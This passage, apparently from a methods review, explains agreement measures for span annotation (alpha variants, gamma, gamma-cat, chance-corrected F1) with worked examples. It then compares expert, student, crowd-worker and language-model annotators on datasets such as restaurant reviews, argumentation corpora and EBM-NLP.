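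This weighting is reasonable when the amount of text matters. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* reports unitizing alpha for the functional parts of judgments, from 0.879 for background facts to 0.454 for procedural history. Converting the spans to whole sentences hardly changed the values. The values are based on lengths of text, so they indicate how consistently annotators divided up the judgment, and a single misplaced sentence in a long section has little effect.

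### Gamma

Gamma treats each span as a whole, so short spans should matter as much as long ones. Comparing two annotators requires deciding which of their spans correspond. Mathet and colleagues argue that this decision can't be separated from measuring agreement, because a sensible pairing depends on how different the spans are. Gamma therefore scores the difference between the spans in every possible pair, then chooses the pairing for the whole text with the lowest overall difference.

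The cost has two parts. The positional dissimilarity of spans u and v is

[(|start(u) − start(v)| + |end(u) − end(v)|) / (length(u) + length(v))]²

Dividing by the lengths makes a one-word error count more in a name than in a paragraph, and squaring keeps the penalty for small errors low. The label dissimilarity ranges from 0 for the same label to 1 for labels with nothing in common, and a project can set intermediate values for related labels. The standard version adds the positional and label dissimilarities with equal weight. A span without a partner gets a penalty of 1.

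Measured in tokens, the four kinds of disagreement about "Leeds City Council" have these costs, if organisation and location count as completely different labels:

| Disagreement | Position | Label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span ("City Council") | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Tag (location instead of organisation) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both ("Leeds", location) | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Missing | – | – | 1 |

With two annotators, leaving both spans of a pair unaligned costs 2, so any pair that costs less is worth aligning. This includes the pair in the third row, even though one annotator marked a council and the other a city. Spans that don't overlap can also be aligned. Mathet and colleagues defend this with the example "Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)", where one annotator might mark the name and the other the abbreviation for the same company. The rule is less convincing for "nausea vomiting". If one annotator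 marks only the first word and the other only the second, each has missed a symptom, but gamma pairs the two words at a cost of 1 and treats them as one misplaced span.

In the NIH sentence, pairing "the NIH campus" with annotator 2's span carries a penalty of (2/8)², or 0.0625, and pairing "MD" with it carries a penalty of (4/6)², or 0.44. Either pairing leaves one span alone, which adds a penalty of 1, so the totals are 1.0625 and 1.44. Leaving all three spans alone would give a total of 3. Gamma uses the first pairing because its total is the lowest, and divides that total by the average number of spans per annotator, here 1.5. The result, 0.71, is called the disorder.

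A longer text has too many possible alignments to try one by one. Two annotators with ten spans each could pair them all in 3.6 million ways. Mathet and colleagues first discard pairings whose spans differ too much to appear in any best alignment, about 90 per cent in their experiments, and then find the best alignment with linear programming, a standard optimization method. Aligning three annotators' spans, 100 each, took less than a second. Since the software minimizes the total mismatch over the whole text, it can pair a span with its second-best partner if that leaves a better one for its neighbour.

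Gamma is 1 − δ/δe, where δ is the observed disorder and δe is the average disorder of random annotations. With a single text, the software creates a random annotation by cutting an annotator's version at a random point and swapping the two parts, which changes the spans' positions but keeps their lengths, labels and most of their spacing. With several texts, it compares one annotator's spans in one text with another annotator's spans in a different text, repeating the shorter text until it is long enough. In one example, averaging 16 random samples was enough to estimate δe to within 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and 62 were enough for 1 per cent.

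Mathet and colleagues recommend estimating chance agreement from several texts where possible. Suppose a collection contains positive, negative and neutral passages in equal numbers, but one text has no negative ones. Estimating chance agreement from that text alone treats its annotators as if they were guessing between two labels, although they had three to choose from. This overstates how often they would agree by chance.

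In long texts with few spans, gamma has a simple interpretation. Random annotations then almost never bring two spans close enough to pair, so every span costs 1. With two annotators, dividing by the average number of spans gives an expected disorder of 2, the highest possible value. Gamma becomes

1 − (total cost of the alignment) / (total number of spans)

If every span either has an identical partner or has none, this formula gives exact F1. Otherwise it gives a form of soft F1 in which an aligned pair scores 1 minus half its disorder, so a span in the right place with a completely wrong label earns half a point. On the NIH sentence the result is 1 − 1.0625/3, or 0.65. That is also the highest value gamma can take on this sentence, because the expected disorder can't exceed 2.

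Recent projects use gamma mainly for longer passages. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports it alongside F1 because F1 doesn't correct for chance and is sensitive to whether annotators mark many short spans or a few long ones. The study adds a separate score for texts in which at least one annotator marked nothing. Gamma can't be computed when no annotator marked any spans, because the average number of spans is then zero and the disorder is undefined.

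*ConspirED* (2025), a dataset of passages showing traits of conspiracy theories, reports a gamma of 0.57 for spans with labels and 0.49 for boundaries alone. The paper attributes the gap to annotators who found similar content and agreed on its traits but marked spans of different lengths. But adding labels can't lower the disorder of an alignment of the same spans, so something else must explain part of the gap. Labels also raise the disorder expected by chance, which raises gamma, and the two calculations used different sets of units, 3,710 with labels and 2,798 without. The two values therefore don't show on their own that the annotators agreed more on labels than on boundaries.

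The evidence that gamma behaves well comes mostly from simulations. Mathet and colleagues added increasing amounts of error to an artificial reference annotation by moving boundaries, deleting or splitting spans, or changing labels. Gamma fell steadily from 1 towards 0 as the errors increased, while the withdrawn alpha sometimes rose again or became negative. However, Mathet and colleagues invented gamma and also built the simulator, which by design treats errors on short and long spans as equally important. Alpha might have performed better in a test that weighted errors by length.

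### Gamma-cat: agreement on labels alone

A low gamma doesn't show whether annotators disagreed about positions or labels. Mathet's *The Agreement Measure γcat a Complement to γ Focused on Categorization* introduces gamma-cat to measure agreement on labels separately. Gamma-cat uses gamma's alignment, drops the spans without partners and takes a weighted average of the label dissimilarity of the remaining pairs. Each pair's weight is 1 minus its positional dissimilarity, because two spans that barely correspond may not refer to the same thing. The expected value again comes from random resampling. Gamma-k does the same for one label at a time.

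Mathet's main argument against cuα, the corresponding alpha, is that it gives longer spans more weight. Suppose two annotators mark "Barack Hussein Obama II" and later "Obama", and agree on only the first label. They agree on half the labels, but a score weighted by words would be 80 per cent. cuα also compares any spans that intersect, so a misplaced boundary can count as a disagreement about labels. In a simulation that shifted spans without changing labels, gamma-cat stayed above 0.9 at a level of shifting that lowered cuα to 0.5.

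Gamma-cat should accompany gamma and not replace it. If one annotator marks 100 spans and the other finds only 50 of them but gives those the same labels, gamma-cat is 1.

### Random spans of fixed length

Li and colleagues keep F1 as the measure of agreement and calculate the value expected by chance. Their model fixes the number and lengths of the spans that each annotator marked in a text and treats every possible placement as equally likely, usually requiring that spans from the same annotator don't overlap. The corrected score is (F1 − expected F1) / (1 − expected F1).

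In the NIH sentence, annotator 1's spans of three tokens and one token have 20 possible placements, and annotator 2's five-token span has three. Over the 60 combinations, the annotators share 3.1 tokens on average. Expected token-level F1 is therefore 6.2/9, or 0.69, and correcting for chance lowers the observed 0.89 to 0.64. For longer texts, Li and colleagues avoid listing combinations. The number of shared tokens is the sum of the overlaps between pairs of spans, so they calculate the expected overlap of each pair and add the results.

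The first simulation shows the effect of unmarked text. In a text of 20 tokens, one annotator marks spans of two, three and four tokens, and the other marks the same spans but makes each one token longer. Token-level F1 is 0.857 and the F1 expected by chance is 0.534, so the corrected score is 0.694. Adding ten tokens that neither annotator marks leaves the observed F1 unchanged, but expected F1 falls to 0.354 because annotators are less likely to mark the same places by chance in a longer text. The corrected score therefore rises to 0.779.

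Li and colleagues also prove that expected agreement approaches zero when the text is much longer than all the marked spans together. Two random annotations can agree only if some of their spans overlap. The share of random placements with no overlap is a fraction whose numerator and denominator each have one factor per span. In a text of n tokens, each factor is close to n when n is large, so the fraction approaches 1.

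*MultiGraSCCo* (2026), a benchmark for removing personal information from texts in several languages, relies on the same reasoning, using pairwise F1 with overlap matching because chance agreement on such sparse spans is close to zero. Chance agreement is again higher for labels. Two of the dataset's categories account for 82 per cent of the marks, so annotators who guessed labels in the observed proportions would agree on about 35 per cent of the spans they both found.

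Chance agreement can be substantial in short texts. Li and colleagues applied their correction to 11 NER models on the 3,453 test sentences of CoNLL-2003, scoring each sentence separately. The best model's F1 fell from 0.932 to 0.913 and the worst model's from 0.785 to 0.730, which implies chance agreement of about 0.2. The correction did not change the models' ranking on the full test set. On one half of the set, the third and fourth models swapped places, but their uncorrected scores had differed by only 0.0001.

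The stable ranking is unsurprising because all 11 models are scored against the same gold standard and mark similar amounts of text. Chance agreement is therefore nearly the same for each model, and subtracting it spreads out the scores without changing their order. The correction should matter more for comparisons between agreement on single sentences and agreement on whole documents.

On tokens, the correction also adds little to Cohen's kappa. If every token were equally likely to fall inside a random span, the corrected F1 would equal kappa. The two differ only because long random spans cover the middle of a short text more often than its ends. In the first simulation, kappa is 0.706 and then 0.783, close to the corrected F1 values of 0.694 and 0.779. When the NIH sentence is part of a 100-token passage, both are 0.88. The model's advantage is that it can also correct other scores that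 are summed over pairs of spans, for which kappa has no equivalent.

### Li and colleagues' objection to alpha

Li and colleagues consider alpha unsuitable for extracting information from text. They argue that it includes disagreements about irrelevant segments, and that these can outweigh the names or symptoms that matter when relevant information is sparse. They support this with simulations in which adding ten unmarked tokens makes chance agreement less likely. Expected disagreement should then rise, but in uα it falls from 0.531 to 0.470.

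One defence of alpha is that the two calculations count different things. uα covers the whole text, and annotators who guess agree more often when more of the text is blank. Observed disagreement also falls, from 0.15 to 0.10, and the final uα rises from 0.718 to 0.787, almost the same as the corrected F1. The other alpha in the comparison has the values that the 1995 formula gives, whereas the current Uα, which ignores gaps, is 0.73 with or without the extra tokens.

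A second simulation, which is a stronger objection to uα, replaces the three spans with a single long one and keeps the number of marked tokens the same. Long spans in a short text are almost bound to overlap, since a 12-token span in a 20-token text always covers the middle four tokens. The corrected F1 therefore falls from 0.694 to 0.597, but uα rises to 0.745. This rise is largely an effect of the tiny text. If either pattern were repeated many times over a long document, uα would settle at 0.70, and the corrected F1 would also be nearly the same for both patterns. uα moves in the wrong direction here, but the error would be barely noticeable in a dataset of ordinary size.

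Ignoring gaps also has a drawback. Two people are less likely to pick out the same sentence by chance from a whole book than from a paragraph, but Uα doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Li and colleagues' last simulation shows a more serious weakness in all the measures based on length: one long span can count for as much as several short ones. The gold standard has five spans of three tokens and one of 16. The first annotator finds only the five short spans, and the second finds only the long one. Exact F1 is 0.91 for the first annotator and 0.29 for the second. Token F1 is 0.65 for the first and 0.68 for the second, and the correction puts the first ahead by only 0.002. The 1995 alpha is 0.29 for the first and 0.91 for the second. Uα, computed with Krippendorff's current formulas, is 0.29 for the first and 0.58 for the second. Gamma can reach 0.91 for the first annotator but at most 0.29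 for the second, because it counts spans.

Researchers also disagree about whose habits should define chance agreement. Li and colleagues model each annotator and each text separately, and object that Krippendorff's 2016 method pools different texts and so can't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Mathet and colleagues favor pooling because the peculiarities of one text come from its content. They also treat annotators as interchangeable, as pi and alpha do, which suits the usual aim of estimating how reliable the rest of a dataset is.

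None of these models accounts for annotators choosing only among plausible phrases, because they also move spans to places that no annotator would mark. Randomly placed spans rarely coincide exactly, so for the two annotators who each picked ten of 20 plausible phrases at random, correcting for chance would leave exact F1 close to 0.50.

### Any distance between annotations

Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, use alpha more generally, since it works with any function that gives a distance between two annotations. Observed disagreement is the average distance between annotations of the same item, and expected disagreement is the average distance between annotations of different items. They tried this on seven tasks, including tagging text, drawing boxes on images, translating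 sentences and building syntax trees.

For several spans in one text, they suggest measuring the distance from each span to the other annotator's nearest span, averaging these distances for each annotator, and taking the mean of the two averages. With gamma's positional dissimilarity as the distance, the NIH sentence scores only 0.16, because annotator 2's long span can be the nearest neighbour of both "MD" and "the NIH campus". Gamma matches the long span to only one of them and adds a penalty for the other. The nearest-neighbour method therefore penalizes differences in the number of spans less than gamma does.

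The freedom to choose a distance also makes alpha hard to interpret. Braylan and colleagues found that the value indicating acceptable agreement varies greatly with the task and the distance function. For example, two good translations of one sentence may share few words, so the distance between them is large and alpha is low. Yet nearly every such pair may be closer than translations of two different sentences, which would be strong evidence that the annotators were not guessing.

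They therefore compare the whole distributions of distances, not just their averages. One of their two measures uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two sets of numbers follow the same distribution, and helps choose a distance function that separates real pairs from chance pairs. The other, σ, is a lower bound on the share of observed distances that are significantly smaller than chance. Unlike an alpha of 0.8, a σ of 0.8 has a similar meaning for spans and for syntax trees. But being closer than chance is a low standard for span annotation, because two annotators who mark roughly the same paragraph will meet it even if their boundaries are too inconsistent to train a model on.

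### Which measure suits which task

The choice depends largely on whether a span counts as one thing or as an amount of text, and on whether unmarked text should affect the score. The NIH sentence shows how much this matters:

| Measure | Sentence alone | With 93 unmarked tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| Uα | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| uα | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Gamma | at most 0.65 | at most 0.65 |
| Token-level F1, corrected with random spans | 0.64 | 0.88 |

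For names, symptoms and other short spans in long documents, exact and overlap F1 are usually enough, because chance agreement on positions is negligible. If a few labels dominate, gamma-cat or ordinary alpha on the matched spans should accompany the F1 scores. In single sentences, where chance agreement can reach 0.2 or more, the correction by Li and colleagues is useful but so far covers only two annotators. Token-level kappa gives nearly the same result with less work unless the spans are long compared with the text.

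Gamma is better suited to passages whose number and extent are matters of judgement, such as propaganda techniques, conspiracy traits or shifts of topic. It also suits tasks where one annotator's spans may overlap or nest, which the alphas don't allow. James also recommends gamma for unitizing, but notes that it has no standard scale for judging whether a value is good. Values are therefore most useful for comparing versions of the same task, for example before and after a change to the guidelines.

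uα fits tasks that divide up most of a text and in which the quantity of text matters, such as measuring how much of a judgment is legal analysis or how much of a speech is about taxes. In such tasks it does no harm that two neighbouring spans with the same label count as one. If the breaks between neighbours matter, as in dividing a conversation into topics, uα is a poor choice because it hardly registers them. James suggests boundary edit distance for this, which counts the changes needed to turn one annotator's divisions into the other's. Uα is useful for a narrower question, namely how well spans fit when annotators have already found the same passages.

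## Who annotates: experts, students, crowd workers and language models

How closely annotators agree depends on who they are, what text they annotate and how agreement is measured. Crowd workers, students, specialists and language models all mark spans for published datasets. These groups differ most when they must choose the spans as well as the labels.

Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, compared experts, students, crowd workers and a language model on German restaurant reviews. Annotators looked for every opinion in a sentence and gave each a category, such as food or service, and a sentiment, such as positive or negative. In the harder version, they also marked the phrase that the opinion was about. The team recruited 30 crowd workers through Prolific, half for each version. Three crowd workers and three computing students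 marked each batch of 200 sentences, and the language model Gemma 3 went through all 1,000 sentences five times with different random seeds. Two experts who had done such work before marked a separate set of 924 sentences, so their figures come from different text.

| Annotators | F1 without phrases | F1 with phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 87.2 | 72.2 |
| Crowd workers, three per batch | 79.0 | 32.4 |
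| Students, three per batch | 63.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 3, five runs | 97.2 | 90.2 |

Agreement fell by 15 points for the experts and by 47 for the crowd workers when they had to mark the phrase. Many crowd workers marked phrases that were too long, or fragments of sentences, and some split a phrase of several words into one-word spans. Their agreement varied between batches from 20 to 62, so a project that hires three crowd workers can't predict its own agreement well from the average.

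The students' agreement without phrases was low because two of them misread the guidelines and gave a neutral label to every category that a sentence didn't mention. Agreement was about 51 in two of the five batches, compared with 82 to 85 in the others. One annotator making this mistake in a group of three lowers two of the three pairwise scores. Donhauser and colleagues then added a warning for the crowd workers, which makes the two groups' scores on this version hard to compare. Most people in both groups had little or no annotation experience, so "student" and "crowd worker" mainly describe how the project recruited them.

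Besides having more experience, the experts discussed their disagreements after each batch and refined the guidelines. Their agreement with phrases rose from 63 in the first batch to 77 in the last. The best group of students, who had no such discussions, reached 64. Part of the gap between experts and everyone else therefore comes from working together, which a project could also arrange for students.

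### Crowd workers and specialists

Older studies found a large gap between crowd workers and experts even on names. In 2014 Rodrigues and colleagues had 47 crowd workers annotate text from CoNLL-2003. Peng and colleagues report that the workers' average F1 against the expert labels was about 60 per cent and the lowest was 17.6 per cent, while experts agree with each other at over 90 per cent. Most adults can recognise the name of a person or a city, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain all of the gap. NER also has rules that are hard to guess, for example that "Czech" in "Czech politics" counts as a "miscellaneous" name.

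Annotating medical text requires medical knowledge as well as guidelines. EBM-NLP (Nye et al., 2018) contains about 5,000 abstracts of clinical trials, with spans marked for patients, treatments and outcomes. Crowd workers labeled most of the abstracts, and medically trained annotators labeled the test set. This is a common way to divide a budget, since training can tolerate some noise, but an error in the test set can cause a correct prediction to be scored as wrong.

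The best-known comparison of experts and crowd workers in machine translation is only partly about spans. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors and ranked translation systems by the results. The ranking differed substantially from an earlier one based on crowd workers' scores for whole segments of text. The professionals also clearly preferred human translations to machine output. But the two groups differed in their task as well as their training, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of looking for specific errors.

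Carefully recruited crowd workers can still be unreliable on a hard task. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (final version 2026), crowd workers marked errors in short texts that language models had written from data on weather, phones and football matches. Applicants had to be native speakers of English with an approval rate above 99 per cent. Of the 230 who took a qualification test, 50 passed and 45 did the work. The authors then checked 108 of the marks and judged 49 correct, 4 partly correct and 31 wrong. Another 17 were on real errors but had the wrong category, and the authors couldn't decide on the remaining 7.

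To pass the test, applicants needed an F1 above 0.5 against the authors' annotations of five texts. On the set of 12 texts from which these five came, the authors' average F1 with one another was only 0.444. The test may therefore have selected people who happened to read the texts as the authors did, not necessarily the most accurate annotators. Peng and colleagues used a similar filter. They gave 27 students a seven-minute introduction, asked them to label difficult names, and kept only the 14 whose labels matched at least one published version of the dataset for 80 per cent of the names. Such a filter removes careful people with unusual readings as well as careless people, and it makes the remaining annotators look more alike.

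### Native language, specialist training and authorship

Annotators within one group can differ from each other as much as the groups do. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students labelled sentences from English TED talks as evaluative or not, and then as expressing an emotion, a judgement of somebody's behaviour or an assessment of a thing. None was a native English speaker. Fifteen spoke German, six came from Spain, two from Russia and one from Turkey. Two students labelled each talk, and a senior linguist labelled 440 sentences as the gold standard.

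Agreement on whether a sentence was evaluative reached a kappa of at least 0.51 in four of the eleven subject areas and was much lower for history and psychology. Imamovic and colleagues attribute the low values to weak English, unfamiliar subjects, fatigue and lack of interest. But they had no comparison group of native speakers, and different students worked on different subjects, so low agreement could come from either a difficult subject or a badly matched pair of students. Students with excellent English also disagreed. One considered "We have knowledge" a plain fact, while another and the senior linguist read it as a positive assessment.

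For the talks on entertainment, the two students' agreement was among the highest of any subject, but when Imamovic and colleagues added the senior linguist's labels, agreement was among the lowest. The students apparently shared an idea of what counts as evaluative that the linguist rejected. They may still have been right, since the comparison relies on one linguist who labelled only 40 sentences per subject, but their agreement with each other was not evidence of that.

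The team chose labels for whole sentences because annotators had struggled to decide where an evaluative expression begins and ends, so the results may not carry over to spans. In the restaurant reviews, crowd workers agreed more than students did on labels alone, but much less than students once they had to mark phrases, so a ranking of annotators based on sentence labels can reverse for spans.

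Native speakers with a background in linguistics can still disagree widely about where the arguments in a text are. Lindahl (2025), in *LLMs as annotators of argumentation*, used three Swedish datasets whose annotators all had this profile. When eight of them marked argumentative passages in online discussions, token-level alpha was 0.39. When two of them marked the premises and conclusions of arguments in newspaper editorials, it was 0.15.

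Local knowledge matters more for names. Peng and colleagues sorted 64 disagreements in Bavarian texts by cause and classed 67 per cent as annotator error. Some of these errors involved places such as Feucht, a small Bavarian town that an annotator from elsewhere might not recognise. But many of the labels counted as errors would have been acceptable under some version of the English guidelines, so the figure partly reflects how strictly Peng and colleagues applied the Bavarian ones.

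Researchers often annotate their own datasets. They know the guidelines better than anyone they could hire, but they may also fill gaps in them with unwritten knowledge that they share. Even so, they don't always agree closely. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, the seven authors who annotated the 12 texts reached a gamma of only 0.399, although their team had written the guidelines.

Authors may also review labels that they helped to create. For the expert version of their training data, Donhauser and colleagues had the existing labels reviewed by one doctoral student who had helped to curate the original dataset. The student accepted 1,333 labels, revised 92 and deleted 10. The 93 per cent acceptance rate may mean that the labels were good, but reviewers sometimes leave wrong marks in place, as the translators did in the study by Riley and colleagues. Agreement between reviewers also can't be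 measured when there is only one.

Age and ethnicity may affect which words people mark. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, asked people from six demographic groups to highlight the words that justified a label in sentiment and common-sense reasoning tasks. The highlights differed systematically between groups, and the words that language models relied on best matched those highlighted by older and white annotators. The differences may be smaller in NER, because marking names under written rules is a stricter task than highlighting reasons. Most datasets offer no way to check this. *LLMs as Span Annotators* collected no demographic information about its crowd workers, and neither did Donhauser and colleagues.

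### Language models against people

*LLMs as Span Annotators* compares six language models with people on three tasks. On texts about weather, phones and football, the best models agreed with the crowd workers about as well as the crowd workers agreed with each other. The models did worse at finding propaganda techniques in news articles, a task with 18 categories. The experts who annotated those articles reached a gamma agreement score of 0.31 before they resolved their differences, while the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 0.16 against the experts' final labels. On the third task, marking translation errors, too few texts had two human annotators for a fair comparison.

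The authors also judged a sample of 216 marks by the models and found 49.5 per cent correct, compared with 45.3 per cent for the crowd workers. From this they conclude that models make errors at a similar rate to skilled crowd workers. The comparison is rough, because the models' marks came from two tasks and the crowd workers' from only one. With samples of this size, either percentage could be off by seven to nine points by chance. The sample of model marks also gave every category equal weight, so rare kinds of error count for more than they would in the full data.

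Only 24 per cent of the characters in the model marks that the authors judged correct were also in crowd workers' marks of the same category. The figure is 51 per cent if categories don't have to match. Some of the mismatch must come from differences in boundaries and labels, but much of it suggests that people and models each found real errors that the other missed. Scoring the models against the crowd workers' labels would therefore count many correct marks as mistakes. The check covered only existing marks, so it can't show how many errors both people and models missed.

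Some of the models' mistakes were like those of a hasty person, such as calling a rounded number misleading or finding a real contradiction but labelling it incoherent. Others would be strange in a human annotator. Models marked wind speeds as unsupported although the data contained them, and GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error while explaining that it was consistent with the data.

Lindahl gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly the same guidelines that the Swedish annotators had, except that for the editorials the models got a list of descriptions instead of a book on types of argument. The table shows alpha calculated over tokens.

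| Text and task | People | Alpha among people | Alpha between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 editorials, parts of arguments | 2 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 9 forum threads, argumentative passages | 8 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 403 tweets, objects of praise or criticism | 4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Adding Claude's annotations to the human ones left alpha unchanged for the forum threads and the tweets, and raised it from 0.15 to 0.16 for the editorials. GPT-4o usually marked less text than people did, and adding its annotations lowered alpha in all three datasets. Lindahl had to leave out 97 of the original 500 tweets because a model had skipped them or returned them in the wrong format. The models also corrected spelling mistakes in the text they returned, so their spans no longer matched the original exactly.

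Lindahl also found disagreements in which the models followed the guidelines better than the people did. The guidelines for the tweets were to mark the shortest possible spans. In a tweet saying that Sweden should continue to be a humanitarian superpower, the models marked only "humanitarian superpower", while the people marked the whole sentence.

These models are several generations old. Goyal, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Span Annotation*, tested eight newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 100 documents from each of five datasets. The best exact F1 for any model and prompt was 36.9 per cent on EBM-NLP, 57.5 per cent on financial figures with 139 possible labels, and 38.4 and 53.2 per cent on two synthetic datasets of personal details. The best score on the fifth dataset was 23.0 per cent, but the task there is to classify the emotion of whole comments,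 so the score is weak evidence of how well models choose spans.

Part of the gap between such scores and experts' agreement on names comes from the scoring. Before comparing a model's answer with the gold standard, the software joins any two of the model's spans that have the same label and are fewer than ten characters apart. In an example from EBM-NLP, the gold standard has "intensive treatment" and "parent training" as two spans with only "or" between them. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the eight models, marked exactly these two spans. As Goyal and colleagues describe it, the software would join them into one span that matches nothing in the gold standard.

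Goyal and colleagues conclude that models mainly fail by missing spans and that they place boundaries precisely when they find one. Their evidence is that a looser matching rule raised F1 by less than three points on average. But for spans of fewer than 100 characters, the looser rule allows each boundary to be off by only one character, so a model that marked "children" where the gold standard has "young children" would still get no credit. The small gain shows that few boundaries were off by a single character, but it doesn't show how many were off by a word.

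However, models miss many spans. In the same example, GPT-OSS-120B marked the patients' disorder in the title of the abstract but not their age group or the treatment. In *Using ChatGPT for Annotation of Attitude within the Appraisal Theory*, Imamović, Deilen and colleagues (2024) found that most of the evaluative expressions ChatGPT marked in 11 English texts were correct, but that it missed many others. People miss spans too, as the clinicians who marked nursing notes did, but a second person often notices what the first one missed. A second model may not if it misses the same kinds of span as the first.

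Models are attractive anyway because they cost so little. *LLMs as Span Annotators* reports that annotating 1,000 texts cost about 500 dollars with crowd workers and 3.60 dollars with OpenAI's o3-mini. Donhauser and colleagues paid about 41 pence for each sentence that three crowd workers annotated, and estimate that running an open model themselves costs at most a quarter of a US cent per sentence. Because models are so cheap, human annotators may use them too. Donhauser and colleagues had forbidden outside help but could not rule out that some students or crowd workers used a language model. If any did, the difference between people and models would look smaller than it is.

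A project can also combine people and models. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models alone, people alone and people with a model's help at annotating events in the news, in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*. They concluded that models are good assistants but not good independent annotators. In *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators*, Negi, Waskow and colleagues (2026) also had models settle differences between annotations. People who start from a model's annotations don't work independently, so they still need to annotate some text without help.

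### How the prompt changes the annotator

How a language model annotates depends heavily on the prompt, whereas students and crowd workers draw on their own background. In trials for *LLMs as Span Annotators*, removing the detailed guidelines lowered the F1 of Llama 3.3 from 0.20 to 0.11 and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 0.25 to 0.20. Five worked examples raised Llama's score to 0.25 and lowered DeepSeek's to 0.21. Asking Llama to reason before answering lowered its score to 0.09, because the reasoning led it to leave real errors unmarked and the average number of spans it marked per text fell from 2.4 to 0.8.

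Goyal and colleagues found even larger effects. With only the names of the 139 financial labels in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 8.8 per cent. Adding a definition of each label raised it to 57.5 per cent. On one of the datasets of personal details, definitions lowered the scores of all eight models. One possible reason is that models can already recognise an address or an account number, and a definition that differs slightly from the dataset's conventions causes errors. A language model wrote the definitions and the team checked them by hand, so they may not have been the rules that the original annotators followed.

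A description of a dataset annotated by a model is incomplete without the prompt. The choice of prompt can also bias a comparison with people in the model's favour. Imamovic and colleagues tried three prompts and kept the one whose results best matched the senior linguist's labels. They report that models' labels were closer to the linguist's than the students' labels were, but the students had no comparable chance to adjust to the linguist's judgement.

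### Why models agree with each other

Gemma's five runs agreed with one another far more than any group of people did, but all five came from one model with one prompt. If the model misinterprets a category, it will probably make the same mistake in every run. Repeated runs also agreed more than people did on labels for whole texts in a study by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues, cited by Lindahl. People rated the quality of arguments with an agreement of 0.37 to 0.40, while repeated runs of the same model reached 0.73 to 0.98. Such figures measure how consistent one model is, not whether other annotators would reach the same labels.

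Different models can also share tendencies, which raise their agreement whether or not their annotations are correct. Developers train them on much of the same text, and researchers usually give them the same prompt. In Lindahl's editorials, both models labelled more arguments as appeals to consequences than as any other type, but neither human annotator did.

Language models can agree with each other more than people do and still be less accurate. Suppose a text contains 100 spans, of which 60 are easy to notice. Two models each mark the 60 easy spans and nothing else, so the F1 between them is 1, but each scores only 0.75 against the correct answer. Two people each mark 80 of the 100 spans and nothing else, and each misses 20 at random, independently of the other. They share 64 spans on average, which gives an F1 of 0.80 between them, and each scores 0.89 against the correct answer. Together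 the people find 96 of the spans on average, while the models together find only 60.

Lindahl's figures suggest that the two models chose similar passages in the editorials, although Claude marked 71 per cent of the tokens and GPT-4o only 34 per cent. With such different amounts, alpha can't exceed about 0.26 even if Claude marked everything that GPT-4o did, and 0.26 is the value Lindahl reports. If the percentages and alpha both cover all 30 editorials together, Claude marked nearly everything that GPT-4o marked, and the models disagreed mainly about how much to mark. The two people marked similar amounts, 62 and 59 per cent of the tokens, but their alpha of 0.15 means that they had only about 40 per cent of the tokens in common, slightly more than the 37 per cent expected from random marking.

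The forum threads show a weaker version of the same pattern. The two models' alpha of 0.43 implies that about 84 per cent of the tokens GPT-4o marked were also in Claude's spans. The corresponding figure for one human annotator, who marked about as much text as Claude, was 71 per cent. The difference between the models' alpha and the human annotators' alpha of 0.39 is less informative. The human value covers eight people, one of whom marked very little, so some pairs of people probably agreed at least as well as the two models.

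On the tweets, the models agreed less than the people. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because models that make similar choices can still have a low alpha if one marks much more text than the other. GPT-4o marked 10 per cent of the tokens and Claude 33 per cent, which limits alpha to about 0.36 however similar their choices are. Where both models marked the same text, they almost always agreed on whether the attitude was positive or negative, with an alpha of 0.97 compared with 0.82 for the people.

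Two models might agree because they make the same mistake, or because both apply the guidelines more strictly than people do, as they did with the humanitarian superpower. Agreement alone doesn't show which, so someone has to compare the models' labels with careful human annotation. In the forum threads, adding Claude to the human annotators left alpha unchanged, and adding GPT-4o instead lowered it slightly. The models agreed more closely with each other, but this had not brought them closer to the human readings.

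Donhauser and colleagues tested Gemma's labels by training other models on them and scoring those models against the two experts' annotations. With phrases included, a fine-tuned Llama model scored 66.2 when trained on Gemma's labels, 69.3 on the students' and 71.5 on the expert's, even though Gemma's runs had agreed with one another far more than the students had. When Gemma itself did the task with 50 labelled examples in its prompt, however, it scored higher with examples it had labelled (65.6) than with the expert's (63.4). Donhauser and colleagues suspect this is because the same model produced and used the examples.

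## What two annotators can and cannot show

An agreement figure usually comes from two people who annotated some of the text, and both the people and the text are samples. James explains that researchers using numerical ratings can treat the annotators as the only ones of interest or as a random draw from a larger population. The same distinction applies to spans. If only these two annotators are of interest, the figure estimates how well they agree on texts of this kind. If they are a random draw, it estimates how well any two suitable people would agree, but from only one pair. Reliability is about the second case, because it concerns the labels other annotators would produce.

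Ten possible annotators form 45 pairs, and a study with two annotators observes only one of those pairs. Suppose that eight of the ten read the guidelines in the same way, and any two of these eight agree on 85 per cent of decisions. The other two each read the guidelines differently, and any pair that includes either of them agrees on 60 per cent. Then 28 pairs agree at 85 per cent and 17 at 60 per cent, for an average of 76 per cent. A project that hires one pair at random has a 38 per cent chance of getting one that agrees at the lower rate. Annotating more text brings the result closer to that pair's true value, but it doesn't measure agreement in the other 44 pairs.

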